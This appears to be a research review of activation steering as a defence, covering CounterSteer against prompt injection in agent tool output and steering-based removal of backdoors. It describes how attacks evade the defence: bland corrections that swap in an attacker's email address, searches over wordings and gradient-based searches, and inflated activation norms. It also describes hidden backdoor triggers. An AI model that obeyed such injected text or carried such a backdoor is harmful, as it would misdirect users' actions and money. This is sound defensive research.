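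Two of the five models passed with exceptions. Gemma-4-31B already followed every injection in the test, so adding the direction couldn't raise the rate. For GLM-4.5-Air, directions from separate parts of the data had a cosine similarity of about 0.3, below the target of 0.7. Russinovich still kept the direction because it passed the later tests.

The effect of steering along a direction can also differ between models. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) had argued that injections work because the model mistakes them for the user's words. Steering along a direction that separates user text from tool text changed the attack success rate in gpt-oss-20b but had no effect in Qwen3-30B. The final vector for gpt-oss-20b includes some of that direction.

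### An edit that is always on

The serving software already tracks which tokens came from a tool. While the model reads the prompt, the software edits the activation h of each of these tokens at three layers:

u = h − ασd

h′ = (|h| / |u|) u

Here d is the direction scaled to length 1, σ is the typical spread of activations along d, and α is the strength of the edit. The second line restores the activation's original length, so the edit changes only its direction.

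For example, let d = (1, 0) and ασ = 3. The edit changes the activation (3, 4) to (0, 4), and restoring its original length of 5 gives (0, 5), which has no component along d. An activation twice as long, (6, 8), becomes (3, 8), or about (3.5, 9.4) after its length is restored. Its cosine with d falls only from 0.6 to 0.35, so the same edit has less effect on longer activations.

CounterSteer makes this edit to all tool output, whether it is a train timetable or an attack. Unlike conditional steering, it doesn't first check whether the text looks harmful, so an attacker has no detector to evade and must instead write text that still works after the subtraction. An attack could succeed if it persuades the model without relying on d, or if its activations have such a large norm that the edit barely changes them.

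CounterSteer leaves the model unmodified in conversations without tool output, so it can't weaken refusals in them the way the compliance and JSON vectors did. But it also doesn't protect against an injection in text the user pastes into the chat.

### Results on five models

Russinovich tested the vectors on new samples that each required a single tool call, and on AgentDojo, a benchmark of multi-step agent tasks. The attack success rate is the share of cases in which the attacker achieved their goal. The last column gives the number of tasks the steered model completed when there was no attack, as a percentage of the number the unsteered model completed.

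| Model | Attack success, new samples | Attack success, AgentDojo | Normal tasks kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 59–98% → 0–13.5% | 47.5% → 7.9% | 94.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 52–100% → 0–17.3% | 48.9% → 7.2% | 94.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87–96% → 0–3.8% | 23.9% → 0.6% | 92.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air (106B) | 81% → 1.9% | 22.2% → 5.6% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21% → 3.8% | 10.0% → 5.0% | 100% |

The ranges cover different sets of samples. The highest remaining rates, 13.5% and 17.3%, come from parameter manipulation. Tool hijacks through web pages fell to zero out of 52 on both of those models. The Llama result is weaker evidence, because that model completed only about a quarter of the normal tasks even without steering. On new samples, successful attacks on Llama fell from 11 to two.

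On gpt-oss-20b, the AgentDojo attacks that still worked against CounterSteer were all on tasks where the user had told the agent to act on the retrieved text. For example, if a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a file, an attacker can add an item to the bill. The added item contains no instruction, so CounterSteer has little to suppress. The operator would still lose money, but Russinovich considers such cases outside the defence's scope, which is reasonable for a vector that targets obedience.

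Filters that delete suspicious text can stop more attacks than steering, but they can also leave the agent able to complete fewer normal tasks. In a comparison on gpt-oss-20b, a filter called PIGuard lowered attack success on AgentDojo to 1.1%, compared with 9.1% for CounterSteer. But with PIGuard the agent completed only 58% of the normal tasks it could do without a defence, compared with 91% with CounterSteer.

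### Attackers who know about the vector

Russinovich also gave an attacker the exact vector and strength used on gpt-oss-20b. A gradient-based search, which uses the model's internal computations to improve the attack text, succeeded in two of 52 episodes. With so few episodes, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 13%. It's also unclear how strong the search was, because on the unsteered model the optimised text succeeded in fewer episodes (22) than the plain injection (26).

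The results look even better on a replay of human-written attacks from a public contest. Of 2,052 episodes, 128 succeeded against the unsteered gpt-oss-20b and none against the steered model. But the contestants had written these attacks for other models and defences, so the test doesn't measure how well they could have attacked CounterSteer.

AutoDojo, an automated attacker, is harder to defend against because it rewrites its injections in response to the defended agent's behaviour. CounterSteer lowered AutoDojo's success rate from 67% to 17.5% on gpt-oss-20b and from 73% to 19% on Qwen3-30B, but only from 38% to 31% on Llama-3.1-8B. Russinovich tested no more than six rounds of rewriting and ran no adaptive tests on Gemma-4-31B or GLM-4.5-Air.

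Another search tried many wordings of each injection against the steered gpt-oss-20b. For tool hijacks, at least one wording succeeded on three of 18 samples. Russinovich had used these samples while developing the defence. The wordings also largely resembled those used to compute the vector, so unfamiliar ones might succeed more often.

An attacker might get round the subtraction in two ways. The first is to write injections that produce longer activations. Russinovich tried this, but the best attempt lengthened them by only 0.6%. A modest increase would have been enough, since lengthening the activations by 25% has the same effect as cutting the steering strength by a fifth, which raised the success rate of parameter manipulation on one set of samples from 9.6% to 59.6%. At a much lower strength, the rate reached 92%, compared with 81% without steering. An operator who weakens the vector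 to protect normal work could therefore make the agent less safe than it would be with no steering. The second way, optimising text so that its activations contain little of the direction d, remains untested.

### The right tool with the attacker's address

CounterSteer's main weakness is parameter manipulation. Suppose a user asks an agent to email a report to a colleague, and a web page mentions in passing that the colleague's address has changed. The agent still emails the report as asked, but uses the new address, which belongs to the attacker.

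When the search over wordings targeted this kind of attack, it succeeded on 13 of the 18 samples with steering and on all 18 without it. (The results show that the defence held on only five samples, although the abstract of *CounterSteer* describes the attack as "only partially resisted (13 of 18)", which could suggest that it held on 13.) Steering reduced the success rate per attempt from 71% to 30%, but an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success.

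Some of the most effective injections were bland corrections that claimed no authority. Russinovich had computed the vector mostly from injections that sounded like orders, and it worked better against those. In one comparison, it cut the success rate of injections that claimed authority by 65–79%, but cut the success rate of a bare instruction by only 34%.

Whether the model adopts the attacker's value also seems to be settled later in these attacks. Russinovich trained probes to predict this from the activations. They scored 0.53 on the injected text, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and 0.82 to 0.90 at the point where the model wrote the value. In between, the model typically quoted the injected sentence in its reasoning and then adopted it. CounterSteer edits only the tool output, not this reasoning.

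Steering each token of the answer only reduced successful attacks on new samples from five to four out of 65, and the search over wordings still succeeded on 11 of 18. The probes could detect the decision at that point, but steering there either came too late or acted on the wrong thing.

SecAlign, which fine-tunes the model to ignore injected instructions, did much better. It failed on only one of the 18 samples, although its training had included the same kinds of wording. An operator who can fine-tune may therefore prefer it. Otherwise, Russinovich recommends combining CounterSteer with software that tracks where each value came from. ROPE, for example, accepts a value for a protected field only if it comes from the user or from a source the user named. This check doesn't depend on how the model represents the text, but Russinovich hasn't tested the combination.

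### Switching off a backdoor

People who download models stripped of their refusals can't compare hashes to check whether the uploader also added a backdoor, because the weights are supposed to differ from the original's. Individuals upload most of these models, and some have millions of downloads.

In *Ghost Hunt*, published in November 2026, Harabor and colleagues tried to use steering to switch off the backdoors in 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters. Their first approach, which didn't require knowing the trigger, borrowed six questions from Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* and computed a probe direction from them. That earlier work had used such probes to detect when a backdoored model was about to misbehave.

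Steering along this direction did no better than random steering. The researchers found no single steering intervention that disabled the backdoor in every model in a family and left the models usable. Similarly, one candidate in *CounterSteer* could separate attacks but not stop them. A test like Russinovich's fourth step would have ruled out the probe direction as a patch.

Any sufficiently large steering vector can disrupt a behaviour, so the comparison with random vectors is important. CounterSteer's advantage over them is real but uncertain in size. On one set of 141 samples, attacks succeeded 2.6% of the time with its vector and 19.1% of the time with a random vector of the same size. That comparison involved only seven directions in total, too few for conventional statistical significance. On the samples used for fitting, attack success rates with random vectors ranged from 0% to 48%.

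A direction built from the trigger worked better in *Ghost Hunt*, but a user normally wouldn't know the trigger. Someone who did could often just delete it from the input, which is a simpler patch. Steering would be more useful when the trigger is an idea that can be worded in many ways, such as any sign that the year is 2028.

### Finding the trigger first

A defender could first try to recover the trigger and then build a vector from it. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner for recovering triggers. Backdoored models tend to memorise the data used to poison them, so the scanner uses methods for extracting memorised text, which can bring out examples containing the trigger. It also uses unusual patterns that triggers cause in the model's attention and output probabilities.

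Qin, Hua and colleagues started from the harmful behaviour instead, searching for steering vectors that produce it without the trigger. They then compared these vectors with SAE features to guess what the trigger means. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. The method also requires the defender to know what the backdoor does, and someone who has just downloaded a model usually won't know that.

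*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* (2026) tested a range of detection methods on a common benchmark. Some could flag a poisoned model, but none reliably uncovered the backdoor itself. Flagging a model may be enough to justify rejecting a download, but it doesn't identify the trigger, which is needed to build a better steering vector.

This difference in knowledge probably explains much of the gap between the two projects. Anyone can write an email containing an order, so Russinovich could collect examples of each model obeying or resisting one. A defender who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger can't collect such examples. The serving software also marks the tool output that CounterSteer has to edit, while a trigger could appear anywhere in the input, so the defender would have to steer much more of the text and accept more damage to ordinary answers.

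### Damage that standard tests miss

Harabor and colleagues found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers. A model may still choose the right letter even if it can no longer write a coherent paragraph.

An ordinary MMLU test would be misleading for CounterSteer because the questions contain no tool output, so steering leaves the score exactly the same. When Russinovich presented the questions as tool output, gpt-oss-20b's accuracy fell from 81% to 70%. Its score on IFEval, a test of following formatting and other instructions, fell from 67% to 52%, while its score on school mathematics didn't change. An agent that has to compare options on a retrieved web page might therefore lose more ability than the AgentDojo figures suggest.

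Those figures also depend on how strictly the checker matches answers. With steering, gpt-oss-20b keeps 94.4% of normal tasks if unusual spaces and dashes count as ordinary ones, and 85.2% if they don't. The higher figure is fair if a person reads the answer, but the lower one may be more relevant if other software needs an exact match. Much of the loss probably comes from the size of the edit and not its direction, since two random vectors of the same size reduced performance on normal tasks even more.

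The measure of success can also hide damage when patching backdoors. *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor* tests a patch on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-2-7B, which had a backdoor that made them give one fixed refusal whenever a trigger appeared. The patch subtracted a vector, built from examples containing the trigger, from the models' activations. The usual test counted the backdoor as gone if the exact refusal no longer appeared. By this measure, the patch was 75% effective on Qwen and 95% on Llama.

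Another model then graded the answers. On Llama, 30.5% of answers were good after the patch, compared with 65.6% without a trigger, so the patch restored 46% of the model's normal performance. On Qwen, it restored 28%. At the layer that scored best on the usual test, nearly 70% of Llama's answers were the same refusal in slightly different words. Steering at an earlier layer produced ten times as many good answers, so a developer who relied on the usual test would have chosen the wrong layer.
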